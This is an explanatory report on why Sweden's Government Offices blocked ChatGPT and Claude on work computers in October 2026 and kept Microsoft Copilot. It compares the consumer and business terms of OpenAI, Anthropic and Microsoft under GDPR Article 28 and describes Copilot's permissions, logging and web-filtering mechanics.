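# Why Sweden's Government Offices kept Microsoft Copilot and blocked ChatGPT and Claude

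## The decision of October 2026 and what it covered

On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices blocked the AI chatbots ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, on staff work computers. Staff who want help from AI must now use tools that the Offices have approved, including Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The Government Offices (Regeringskansliet) are the authority that works directly for the Swedish cabinet. They consist of the Prime Minister's Office and the ministries (Jørgenrud 2026, *Sverige strammer inn på KI*). A few thousand people work there on draft laws, the state budget and Sweden's positions in EU negotiations, and much of what they write stays confidential for a while.

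OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American companies, and their chatbots do much the same work, such as summarising documents, drafting letters, translating and answering questions. The Government Offices still allowed Copilot and blocked ChatGPT and Claude. Part of their reasoning is public, but they keep the part about the security measures around Copilot secret.

A good deal turns on the difference between a model and a service. A model is the trained AI system itself, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. A service is the product through which a person reaches a model, with its own login, its own terms and its own route for the data. One model can sit behind many services. GPT models answer questions on the ChatGPT website, but Microsoft also built Copilot on them, and other companies rent them and put them into products of their own. Suppose that one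 official pastes a paragraph from a draft bill into ChatGPT from a private account, and a colleague pastes the same paragraph into Copilot from a work account. Closely related models may write the two answers, while the paragraph itself has gone to different companies under different contracts. The Government Offices blocked services. (The name "Claude" makes this easy to miss, since Anthropic uses it for the models and for the chatbot alike.)

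### The order of events

Swedish politicians and officials had been using chatbots for some time before anyone blocked them. The best-known user was Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, who told the business daily *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, to get a second opinion on political questions. Critics objected, and a spokesperson replied that no security-sensitive information went into the tools. Euronews (2025) compared his use with what other governments were doing. The European Commission had given its staff an experimental chatbot, GPT@EC, in 2024, and OpenAI had just announced a partnership with the US government that opened ChatGPT to American public servants. In both cases the employer had approved the tool for its staff. Nothing in the reporting on Kristersson suggests that the Swedish government had done the same.

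Early in 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), which runs the state's roads and railways, reviewed how its employees used AI. According to Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*, the internal review found that staff had entered sensitive information into ten different AI tools in ways the reviewers thought problematic. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból* adds that some employees had handled the tools' answers badly.

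The Government Offices had already restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, according to Dolejš and InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). The reports do not give a date for that restriction. The October decision therefore extended an existing practice to two American services.

Ekot, Swedish Radio's news programme, broke the story on Friday 23 October, after its reporters saw what they described as "internal information" from the Offices. The news agency TT relayed the story the same day. TT's text, published by Dagens PS as *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026), reports that from the following Monday staff would no longer be able to use ChatGPT and Claude on their work computers. It credits Ekot throughout and says the Offices are "reportedly" doing this.

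The block took effect on Monday, 26 October. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) reports that it applies to the browser-based versions. Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) adds that anyone who tries to open a blocked site is redirected to Copilot. This is usually done with a web filter, which checks each requested address against a list and redirects the browser when it finds a match. None of these accounts explains how the Offices set up the block. If they use such a filter, it would block paid accounts as well as free ones, because it checks only the address and not the user's subscription.

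It is unclear how many AI services the Government Offices blocked. Il Post refers to "some" and names ChatGPT and Claude in particular. It does not list Google's Gemini or Le Chat, the French service that Kristersson had mentioned, so it is uncertain whether staff can still open them.

Two weeks later, on 6 November, Jørgenrud still described the aim of the decision in TT's terms, as gathering the use of AI in tools that the employer has approved. Digi, the Norwegian site Jørgenrud writes for, had been asking the authorities in Oslo since late October whether their own employees could use open AI services on work machines, and it still had no clear answer. Dagens PS, Il Post and Dolejš quote nobody from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic.

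### The reason that the Offices gave

The official explanation is in an intranet notice from Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director of the Government Offices, who told staff that using AI services without an agreement can have "consequences for our information security". Information security means keeping information confidential, correct and available to the people who need it. According to the TT report in Dagens PS, the block is meant to make sure that employees use the approved services. Il Post adds that some employees had been using AI services without any agreement with the companies behind them to protect the information that staff shared.

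The stated reason is the lack of an agreement between the Offices and a supplier, not the quality of the models. Wettercrantz, as TT quotes the notice, does not accuse ChatGPT or Claude of leaking anything. TT, Il Post and Dolejš mention no incident at the Offices, and they do not report that the Offices had tested and rejected the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Taken literally, the notice would also apply to any other AI service that the Offices have no agreement with, and it would stop applying to ChatGPT once OpenAI and the Offices signed one.

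The Offices authorised Copilot after a risk assessment and after adding further safeguards, Il Post reports. Dolejš writes that they tightened its security following an internal review and withheld the details for security reasons, and InternetUA, citing Ekot and the public broadcaster SVT, reports the same. The accounts differ slightly on the sequence. According to PCWPlus, the Offices reviewed Copilot first and then allowed it with stricter settings, but InternetUA's wording could also mean that staff were already using it when specialists strengthened its security. Holding a product back until it passes a review is a stricter test than fixing one already in use, but the public accounts do not establish which the Offices did.

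Because the list of protective settings is secret, nobody outside the Offices can check whether Copilot needed safeguards that ChatGPT or Claude could not have had, or whether the Offices simply did the work only for Copilot. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing the list could also help attackers get around the settings. The nearest substitute is what other public bodies have published about their own reviews of Copilot.

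Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on the Euronews report, states that Copilot falls under a specific agreement between Microsoft and the Swedish government. This fits the official reason well, though TT's text does not mention such an agreement. It would be odd if none existed, given what Wettercrantz wrote, but its date, scope and exact Swedish party are unknown.

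### What journalists added

Other outlets added reasons that are not in the notice as TT quotes it. PCWPlus, relaying an article on the British site TechRadar, says that without a proper business contract, text that staff enter may end up on outside servers over which the state has too little control. It calls this a particular problem if the processing takes place outside the European Union or if the supplier may use the text to develop its models. Закон і Бізнес leads with the concern that, without a data protection agreement, some AI models may keep confidential input for further training, and that the input may leak.

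These are sensible explanations of why a missing agreement could matter, and Wettercrantz may well have had them in mind, but they come from journalists and are not the stated reason. The worry about training is close to what the notice is about, because a contract can forbid a supplier to train on a customer's text. Processing outside the EU is a separate matter, which depends on where a supplier runs its computers and what it has promised about them. It arises for Microsoft as well as for OpenAI and Anthropic.

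Some retellings went further. InternetUA adds the word "negative" to its quotation of Wettercrantz, where TT has only "consequences". Закон і Бізнес warns in a picture caption that information shared with an AI model becomes essentially public and could reach competitors at any moment. No Swedish official is reported to have claimed this, and it is not how these services work.

The Transport Administration's review is the hardest of the added reasons to interpret. Закон і Бізнес reports Wettercrantz's explanation that the Offices made their decision after the review. Anadolu Ajansı's *İsveç'te hükümet çalışanları yapay zeka araçları ChatGPT ve Claude'u kullanmayacak* (2026) presents the finding of "problematic" use as part of a statement by the Swedish government and doesn't name the Transport Administration, so a reader would think the government's own staff had been investigated. The headline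 of Collins (2026), *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*, uses the reviewers' word to describe the concerns behind the block.

TT does not mention the review, but its report is only a few sentences long, so the omission proves little. Dolejš's longer account cites the review as confirmation that uncontrolled use of AI carries risks but does not call it the cause of the decision, which seems the safest reading. The review shows that staff at one Swedish authority had put sensitive material into tools they should not have used for it, and officials at the Government Offices could reasonably suspect their own colleagues of doing the same. The review cannot explain why the Government Offices kept Copilot and blocked ChatGPT and Claude, because it covered ten tools that the accounts do not name, and Copilot could have been one of them.

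### Who and what the block covers

The block applies only to the work systems of the Government Offices, as PCWPlus points out, and does not affect ordinary residents of Sweden or state employees in general. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's headline, *Швеція заборонила ChatGPT та Claude у державних установах* ("Sweden has banned ChatGPT and Claude in state institutions"), is therefore wrong as a description of this decision.

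People abroad can easily make this mistake because Sweden organises its state unusually. The ministries are small, and several hundred separate authorities, such as the Tax Agency, do most of the work of government. These authorities follow the laws and the cabinet's general instructions but run their own affairs, including their computers, so the Government Offices' digitalisation director cannot block a website at the Tax Agency. The Government Offices employ a few thousand of the more than a quarter of a million people who work for the Swedish state.

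Other authorities have nonetheless reached similar decisions. Ekot surveyed them, and according to TT's summary in Dagens PS, the Tax Agency (Skatteverket) and the National Board of Institutional Care (Statens institutionsstyrelse, or SiS), which runs compulsory care for young people and for adults with addictions, have introduced blocks. The Enforcement Authority (Kronofogden), which collects debts, was still considering the question. All three hold a great deal of personal information that could hurt people if it got out, which may be why they took up the question early, although TT does not report their reasons. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the Tax Agency and SiS kept Copilot, so their blocks are evidence of wider unease about chatbots not covered by an agreement, but only weak evidence of a preference for Microsoft.

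The reports also tend to make Copilot's position look more exclusive than it is. TT writes that the Offices' approved services include Copilot, using the Swedish word *däribland* ("among them"), but does not list the others. Dolejš writes "above all" Copilot. Il Post and InternetUA mention no other approved tool for general use, and with the redirect from the blocked sites, a reader can easily conclude that Copilot is the only one left. TT's wording supports the reading that the Offices keep a list of approved tools that includes Copilot, rather than that they picked Microsoft over its competitors.

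Some staff at the Offices can still use GPT and Claude models through Intric, a platform from a Swedish company of the same name, although TT and Dolejš describe the platform as the Offices' own work. PCWPlus rightly concludes from this that the Offices did not ban the models outright. The continued access is probably the most useful fact in the coverage for understanding what separates Copilot from the blocked services. If the Offices had objected to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models as such, it would make little sense to let any staff keep using them.

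It is less clear which devices and versions the block covers. Published reports mention work computers (*tjänstedatorer* in TT's text) and browser versions, but not work phones. A filter on office computers does not stop an official from using the blocked services on a private phone, and the reports also don't mention whether the Offices have a written rule against that.

### Which Copilot

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and the reports do not specify which one the Offices approved. Three versions are relevant to this question.

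Anyone can use the consumer version with a private Microsoft account by accepting Microsoft's consumer terms. The employer is not involved.

Copilot Chat with a work account looks similar, but the user signs in through their employer, whose agreement with Microsoft governs what happens to the text. The basic version uses the web and whatever the user types, pastes or uploads.

The paid Microsoft 365 Copilot needs a licence for each user. It can also search the organisation's emails, documents, chats and calendars and base its answers on them. These are stored in the organisation's tenant, the closed area of Microsoft's cloud that holds its accounts, files and settings. Copilot is meant to show each user only what that user already has permission to open.

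The consumer version fits poorly with what the Offices have told their staff, because an official who used it would be sending text to a supplier under terms the employer never agreed to, which is exactly what Wettercrantz warned against. The evidence doesn't settle which of the other two versions they use. The redirect sends anyone who tries a blocked site to Copilot, which suggests that everyone in the Offices can use it. That points slightly towards Copilot Chat, which Microsoft includes in ordinary business subscriptions, but an organisation can also buy licences for all its staff, or give everyone Copilot Chat and a few people the paid version. The mention of extra safeguards would fit the paid version, which can access internal files, but a cautious authority might want safeguards for either.

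The main risk with Copilot Chat, as with ChatGPT, is what an official pastes into it, and protection depends mostly on the agreement with the supplier. Microsoft 365 Copilot also creates a risk inside the organisation, because it may show employees files that they technically have permission to open but were never supposed to find.

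## What an agreement with the supplier changes

An official who opens a private ChatGPT or Claude account makes an agreement with the supplier by accepting its consumer terms. The Government Offices are not a party to that agreement, even when the official enters text that belongs to them. They have no right to tell OpenAI or Anthropic what to do with the text, to inspect how the company handles it or to have it deleted, and they may not know that the account exists.

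An official can do some of this alone, such as deleting a chat or opting out of having chats used for training. The employer then has to trust each employee to find the right setting, and it can't rely even on that once someone changes jobs and keeps the account.

The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) applies only to people acting "wholly or mainly outside" their "trade, business, craft or profession", and users promise not to use the service for business purposes. An official who summarises ministry documents in a free Claude account is acting inside a profession, so the terms arguably don't cover that use. The same terms apply to Claude Pro, a paid plan for individuals.

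An official cannot supply the missing agreement by buying a business plan with a private card. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a person to accept them for an organisation only with the legal authority to bind it. OpenAI (2025) asks for an assurance of that authority in its data processing addendum, which sets out how it handles business customers' personal data. Few people at a public authority have this power, and officials who want help with a memo rarely do.

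The two kinds of terms also differ on disclosing text to governments. Anthropic reserves the right to report private users' prompts to law enforcement at its own discretion. It treats business customers' text as the customer's confidential information. If a law or a court requires it to disclose any of that text, Anthropic promises to tell the customer, unless expressly prohibited, and to cooperate if the customer tries to prevent or narrow the disclosure. The Government Offices have no such promise for text in an employee's private account.

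### What Article 28 requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to handle personal data is the controller, and a supplier that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. When an official uses a chatbot for work, the authority is normally the controller. Under Article 28, it must use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees and have a binding written contract with each, called a data processing agreement.

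The contract has to describe the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of personal data and the groups of people concerned. It also has to oblige the supplier to:

- handle the data only on the customer's documented instructions, including any transfer out of the EU, unless EU or national law requires something else
- put everyone who works with the data under a duty of confidentiality
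- keep the data secure
- bring in subprocessors only with the customer's written authorisation, and bind them to the same obligations
- help the customer respond to people who want to see, correct or erase their data
- help with security, breach notifications and data protection impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the customer chooses
- give the customer the information needed to check all this, and allow audits and inspections

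The customer can give the supplier general authorisation to use subprocessors. The supplier must then tell the customer about any new ones so that the customer can object.

The consumer terms give an employer none of these rights. They also change the supplier's legal position. When OpenAI or Anthropic decides to use private users' chats to improve its models, it is a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose.

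In practice, most of a customer's "documented instructions" are settings. OpenAI treats the contract and whatever the customer selects in the administration tools as the customer's instructions, so an administrator who shortens the storage period is legally giving OpenAI an instruction. An authority that buys a business plan is also responsible for choosing settings that comply with the law.

Article 28 concerns only personal data. A draft budget can be very sensitive without naming anybody, and ordinary promises of confidentiality then provide most of its protection. OpenAI's addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data, and the company covers other data with broader commitments, such as the statement in its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that an organisation's data always remains confidential. In Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the term includes everything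 the customer submits, so the promises on security and deletion also apply to a memo that contains only figures.

Both addenda are looser than Article 28 on one point. The regulation lets a supplier depart from the customer's instructions only where EU or member-state law requires it, while the OpenAI and Anthropic addenda allow this where any law that applies to the companies requires it. European customers sign with the companies' Irish subsidiaries, but both groups have American parents, and the wording could cover American law.

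The standard forms are also not written for the most sensitive kinds of personal data. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, trade union membership and political opinions. Anthropic enters "None" for these in its description of the processing, and OpenAI writes that it does not intend sensitive data to be transferred, unless a user unexpectedly includes some. A ministry's correspondence contains many people's political opinions, so the Government Offices would probably want to renegotiate this part of the forms.

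### Consumer and business terms compared

All three suppliers have a version for private individuals and a version for organisations, and they handle users' text differently in each. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* sets out its conditions for private users. Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum contain its commitments to organisations, which apply to both Copilot Chat with a work account and the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a template for public bodies, explains how these commitments work for the paid version.

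| Service | Does the supplier train models on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, private account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Normally until the user deletes the chat |
| ChatGPT, business plans | Not by default | For a period that the customer's administrators set, at least 90 days; deleted chats disappear within 30 days |
| Claude, private account | Yes, unless the user opts out, with exceptions even then | Deleted chats disappear within 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
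| Claude, business plans | No, unless the customer opts in | Until someone deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if safety systems flag it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, work account | No, unless the customer instructs it | According to the organisation's own Microsoft 365 settings |

The main difference on training is that a business plan lets the organisation decide for everyone, whereas employees with private accounts each decide for themselves. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) required anyone who wanted to keep using Claude on a private account after 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training. Even if they refuse, Anthropic still trains on chats they have rated with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and on chats flagged for safety review. OpenAI leaves business data out of training by default, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on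 customers' content. An organisation can still choose to share its data for training through a programme described in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

A mistake with a private account can be hard to undo. Users who change their minds can turn the setting off, and Anthropic then stops using their chats for future training. But as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains, the data stays in training runs that have already started and in models that have already learned from it. An authority that discovers such a chat half a year later may get the official to delete it, but it has no way of getting the text out of a finished model. (It is unlikely that the model would repeat one memo to a stranger, though nobody can promise that it won't.)

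The main advantage of an agreement over a private account is that the employer has control over the chats. Anthropic requires business customers to tell their users that the organisation has access to and control over what they submit. The employer can therefore find and delete a chat, or keep it if the law requires that. Storage periods can still be long. OpenAI's entry in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service, gives a minimum of 90 days for ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives no fixed limit for ordinary chats in its business plans, because users want to return to old conversations.

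Under either kind of terms, people at the supplier can sometimes read the text. OpenAI uses automated systems and human review to find private users who break its rules. Anthropic's employees cannot open private chats by default, except when a user shares a chat as feedback or when the company is enforcing its usage policy. If a user allows training, a few staff involved in training may also see the chats. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company first separates the text from the user's identity and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive details. This protects the user better than it protects the contents of a government memo, which may be sensitive whoever typed it. On OpenAI's business plans, a few authorised employees can access the text for specific permitted reasons, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*,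 a machine-written summary.

Business customers who use Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which *Covered Models* lists by name, must let the company keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Automated systems check this data for misuse that only becomes visible across many requests. The rule overrides Anthropic's earlier promises to individual customers that it would store nothing, and it applies even to customers who reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic has offered some organisations a temporary exemption, and in autumn 2026 it began to introduce an arrangement that lets customers keep the monitoring data in a cloud they control. A no-storage agreement that an authority signed in 2025 might therefore not cover the models its staff wanted a year later. Anthropic can also change its general commercial terms 30 days after posting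 the new text.

An official using an approved work account could still use features that the employer's agreement with Microsoft does not cover. For most of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft is a processor and works on the organisation's instructions. The exceptions are some "optional connected experiences", cloud features that Microsoft licenses directly to the individual user. In some cases, Microsoft is a controller for the personal data involved in these features. Administrators can switch them off, but this removes some functions, possibly including web search. The Government Offices' secret safeguards could well include switching these features off, but there is no evidence either way.

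### Subprocessors, audits and liability

Only a business contract gives an employer the rights to object, inspect and claim damages. OpenAI and Anthropic offer fairly similar rights in their business contracts.

| | OpenAI, business terms | Anthropic, business terms |
|---|---|---|
| New subprocessor | Customer has 30 days to object; either side can end the affected service if they find no solution | Customer has 15 days to object on data privacy or security grounds; the two sides then look for a solution |
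| Audit | At most once a year, at the customer's expense; a summary of audit reports may replace it where the law permits | Normally at most once a year, at the customer's expense; more often if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it |
| Data breach | Notice "without undue delay" | Notice within 48 hours |
| End of contract | Return or deletion, as the customer instructs | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and harmful use |
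| Limit on damages | Tied to the last 12 months' spending | The last 12 months' fees |

The OpenAI figure for damages comes from another machine-written summary, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, and the rest of that column from OpenAI's own addendum.

The audit right is limited in practice because few authorities have the staff to inspect an AI company's systems. Most will settle for reports from auditors hired by the supplier. Anthropic has outside firms audit it every year and gives customers the reports on request. This arrangement is common in cloud services. A large customer such as a government may get more from it than a small one, because the supplier has more reason to answer its difficult questions.

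Subprocessors matter because the company that signs the contract often doesn't own the computers it uses. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's published list from June, names Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as infrastructure for all of Anthropic's products. Text that an official enters into Claude may therefore end up on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also publishes a list of its subprocessors for Copilot. These lists are also relevant to where data is processed. A business customer can study them and object to additions, while a private user can only stop using the service.

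The business contract is more useful for the duties it imposes and the control it gives the customer than for the damages it allows after a leak. An authority that had paid Anthropic two million kronor over the past year could recover at most two million, however much harm the leak had done, and nothing for indirect losses. For private users, Anthropic generally limits its liability to six months' fees or €100, whichever is higher, so someone with a free account could normally claim at most €100. Neither sum would make up for the early release of a state budget.

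An agreement can have poor terms. The City of Gothenburg, for example, has criticised Microsoft's terms, although Microsoft has long experience of selling to the public sector. The reason Wettercrantz gave concerns a more basic question, whether the Government Offices have an agreement at all.

### A budget memo in three services

Suppose an official at the Ministry of Finance has a four-page draft on cutting the grant to a government agency. The draft contains figures the cabinet has not settled, the names of two managers whose posts would disappear, and the fact that one of them belongs to a trade union. The official pastes it into a chatbot to get a one-page version.

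With a free ChatGPT account, the contract is between OpenAI and the official. It allows OpenAI to use the text to run and improve its services and, unless the official has opted out, to train models on it. OpenAI's staff may also read the text to check for breaches of its rules. The official had no right to hand over the memo, because the Government Offices are responsible for the personal data in it, have no data processing agreement with OpenAI for such an account, and did not approve the disclosure. Swedish secrecy law may also forbid it. The Government Offices can order the official to delete the chat, but they have no contract with OpenAI to enforce. The two managers could use their GDPR rights to ask OpenAI to erase their details, but only if they found out about the disclosure.

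If the Government Offices bought ChatGPT Enterprise, they would be the customer and OpenAI would be their processor. OpenAI could use the personal data in the memo only to provide the service and on the Offices' instructions, and by default it would not train on the text. The draft would stay in the official's chat history for as long as the administrators had set, unless somebody deleted it sooner. The official could use the tool for this memo only if the employer's internal rules allowed officials to enter that kind of information. The mention of union membership would need particular care because of how OpenAI's standard form treats sensitive data. A data processing agreement doesn't override secrecy rules, so the Offices would still have to determine whether they may show unsettled budget figures to an outside company.

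When an official uses Copilot with a work account, Microsoft is the processor. Microsoft says the paid version stores the official's request and Copilot's answer in encrypted form, under the same terms as the organisation's other Microsoft 365 content. Microsoft may not use them to train its foundation models (the large general-purpose ones) unless the customer tells it to. The Government Offices decide how long to keep the history. They would also have to consider web search. If the official asked how other countries had handled similar cuts, Copilot might send a query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and the query could reveal which agency the cabinet was looking at. Administrators can turn web search off for a single user, a group or the whole organisation. The secrecy question is the same as with ChatGPT Enterprise.

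ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot with a work account therefore give the Government Offices much the same protection on the points that Article 28 covers, while a free ChatGPT account gives them almost none. If they moved the memo from a free account to ChatGPT Enterprise, they would gain most of the contractual protection that Copilot offers, and OpenAI would still be the supplier.

### A Swedish university with all three

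This point matters in practice because Swedish public bodies can sign contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, offers its staff both companies' services. KTH is a state university and therefore a government authority, subject to the GDPR and to the Swedish rules on public access to official records.

KTH's web page on approved tools, *AI services*, lists ChatGPT Edu and Claude for Education, the versions sold to universities. Employees can use both for general purposes such as writing and coding. The page also lists Microsoft Copilot Chat and Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models to organisations that want to build their own services. OpenAI's promise not to train on customers' data by default covers ChatGPT Edu as well as ChatGPT Enterprise.

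KTH also distinguishes between versions of Copilot. It says Copilot Chat, which its employees and students can use, offers "better information security than the free consumer version". Microsoft makes both, so the difference can't be due to the supplier. This fits the view that the terms and the type of account matter a great deal, although KTH doesn't explain on the page how Copilot Chat is safer.

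OpenAI and Anthropic both offer contracts, and KTH, a Swedish authority, has accepted them. By their own account, the Government Offices had no agreement with either company in October 2026. KTH's example makes it hard to argue that this was because no contract was available. It is not public whether the Government Offices asked either company for an offer.

KTH is an imperfect comparison because a university handles less sensitive information than the Government Offices, which prepare the state budget and Sweden's positions in foreign negotiations. Much of KTH's work is teaching material and research that it intends to publish. It also holds personal data about students and staff and some confidential research, and the page reminds employees of their "special responsibility" to protect research results and follow data protection law. Terms that are good enough for a lecture plan may not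 be good enough for budget or negotiation documents, and the list of tools does not show which kinds of information employees may enter into each one. Azure OpenAI, which Microsoft runs, is the only listed tool that KTH recommends for "high security and compliance".

Each extra service also creates work for an authority, which has to buy it, assess the risks, choose the settings and keep up with changes in the terms. KTH does this for several services. Even there, a Microsoft product is available to the most people, since students have access to Copilot Chat but not to ChatGPT Edu or Claude for Education.

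## How Copilot fits into an organisation's Microsoft systems

An authority that already keeps its email, documents and user accounts in Microsoft 365 has done much of the preparation that a new AI supplier would require. Its staff have logins, its files have permissions, and its administrators know the settings. Copilot builds on this setup, but the size of the advantage depends on the version of Copilot, and OpenAI and Anthropic can match more of it than one might expect.

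### One prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An official at the Ministry of Finance might open Word and ask the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise what an agency has written to the ministry this year about its staffing costs. In its documentation for administrators, Microsoft describes the route such a request takes.

1. The official signs in with the work account. Copilot follows the sign-in rules that the employer has set for Microsoft 365, such as a second proof of identity or a requirement to use a computer that meets the employer's security standards.
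2. Copilot receives the question and prepares a search for material that could help to answer it.
3. Copilot searches the official's emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the interface that connects Microsoft's programs to the data in a tenant. The permission check is part of this search, which returns only what the official's own account may open, including any files that somebody once shared too widely. A colleague with wider access could ask the same question and get a fuller answer.
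4. Copilot adds the passages it has found to the question and sends everything to a language model. Microsoft calls this "grounding".
5. The model writes a summary, and Copilot shows it to the official in Word.
6. Microsoft stores the question and the answer in the official's Copilot chat history. The official can reread or delete them there, and administrators can search the stored text with Microsoft's compliance tools.

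The model has no direct access to the ministry's files and receives only the passages that Copilot selects for each question. Microsoft can therefore replace one model with another without changing anyone's permissions. The new model may come from a company whose website the employer has blocked. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft had built a new product, Copilot Cowork, on Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

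### Copilot Chat does not search files

Copilot Chat with a work account follows much the same steps but does not search internal material, as Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* explains. If the official asked it about the agency's staffing costs, it could search the web but would not find the agency's letters.

The official can still supply the letters by pasting in the text or uploading a file, which Microsoft saves in the official's work storage. If a certain setting is on, Copilot Chat can also read an intranet page that the official has open in Edge, Microsoft's browser. Organisations can also set up agents, which are assistants connected to selected internal documents, and staff can question them from Copilot Chat.

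Copilot Chat sends Bing a few search words based on the user's question, leaving out the names of the user and the organisation. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user mentions a possible takeover of a company called Fabrikam and asks about its strategy and finances. Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", but not the mention of a takeover. The search can reveal slightly more when a user uploads a document. In another example, a user uploads an internal strategy paper and asks whether Fabrikam has announced anything similar, and the search includes the paper's main theme.

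Bing searches are among the features for which Microsoft is a controller, so an authority that wants to keep everything under its own agreement has a good reason to turn them off.

If most staff at the Government Offices have Copilot Chat, Copilot's connection to emails and files can't explain much of the choice, because officials paste memos into Copilot Chat just as they would into ChatGPT Enterprise. The remaining advantages are that Copilot's accounts, settings and logs are already in a system the administrators run.

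### What administrators gain

The simplest gain is in managing accounts. When someone leaves a ministry, an administrator can close one account to end their access to email, files and Copilot. Administrators can also give Copilot to some existing user groups and not others.

Logging matters more for security. Before Copilot Chat returns an answer, Microsoft saves the question and answer in Exchange, its email system, within the organisation's tenant. Administrators can view them with Microsoft's search and audit tools. If a draft bill leaked to a newspaper, the Government Offices could check whether anybody had put it into Copilot. They have no such record for private ChatGPT or Claude accounts.

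Retention rules determine how long the organisation keeps these records. For example, a rule can preserve Copilot conversations for a year, even if the employee deletes them from the visible history. The same rules can remove old conversations. An administrator who already manages email this way can do the same for Copilot.

Sensitivity labels are marks such as "Internal" or "Confidential" that people or software attach to documents. A label can also encrypt a document and limit what readers may do with it. Copilot applies these limits, so it will not quote from a file that the user may read but not copy. Administrators can also keep files with a particular label out of Copilot's answers. Labels only help with documents that have them, so an organisation with twenty years of unlabelled documents benefits little from them at first.

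Besides controlling web search, administrators can switch agents on or off and restrict which internal sites Copilot searches, though the exact controls depend on the subscription. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a Microsoft presentation (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), distinguishes Microsoft's commitments from the tools that customers use to manage Copilot's data. The Government Offices' secret safeguards probably consist largely of settings in such tools, since a customer can change those without Microsoft rebuilding anything.

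### What ChatGPT and Claude offer administrators

OpenAI and Anthropic sell many of the same controls in ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, their plans for large organisations. Staff can sign in to either with the work account they use for Microsoft, and closing that account locks them out. Administrators can assign roles, switch features on and off, and export usage records to the organisation's compliance software. Setting this up takes some work, but it is routine for a large IT department.

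Both companies also offer connectors to Microsoft 365, which let ChatGPT or Claude search an employee's Outlook email, SharePoint documents and Teams chats. The organisation's Microsoft administrator can allow or block the connection. The search uses the employee's own permissions, as Copilot's does. With a connector, the official at the Ministry of Finance could ask Claude about the agency's staffing costs and get an answer based on the same letters.

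A connector still sends passages from the ministry's documents to OpenAI or Anthropic, so a second company handles them under a separate data processing agreement. Copilot works within the Microsoft 365 service that already stores the documents, although Microsoft may use subprocessors there.

The tools also differ in how much they can access. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the British competition regulator that outside tools get poorer access to Microsoft 365 than Copilot does, including to Teams meetings, protected files and the document a user has open. Fuller access comes through Work IQ, the part of Copilot that draws together an organisation's people, documents and messages. The provider says customers may need a Copilot licence to use Work IQ with another company's AI.

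Both the provider and Microsoft have an interest in making the gap look large. The provider competes with Microsoft and wants the regulator to act, while the gap helps Microsoft sell Copilot. The provider says Microsoft's marketing presents this access as an advantage over Claude Enterprise. It seems safe to conclude that Copilot has better access, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Better access makes Copilot more useful but not safer. An authority that mainly fears leaks might prefer a chatbot that receives only what staff paste into it, such as ChatGPT Enterprise without connectors or Copilot Chat without agents.

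### How a block on work computers operates

Logs and labels protect only what staff do in the approved tool. An employer blocks the alternatives to try to move the rest of its staff's AI use into that tool.

When an official types in ChatGPT's address, the computer first looks up the site's location in DNS, a kind of internet directory. The employer can provide a version of this directory that omits addresses on a blocklist. It can also route all web traffic through a filtering server or install filtering software on each computer. Web connections are normally encrypted, so a simple network filter can detect which site the official visits but not what they type. To redirect the browser smoothly to Copilot, the employer usually needs some control over the computer, which it has on machines it manages.

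Employers can also filter by account. They install software that decrypts the traffic, adds a tag identifying the organisation's workspace, and encrypts it again. OpenAI and Anthropic can read this tag and refuse access to accounts outside that workspace. The Government Offices could therefore have bought ChatGPT Enterprise and still blocked private ChatGPT accounts on their computers. An authority without a workspace has no accounts to let through, so it makes sense to block the whole site.

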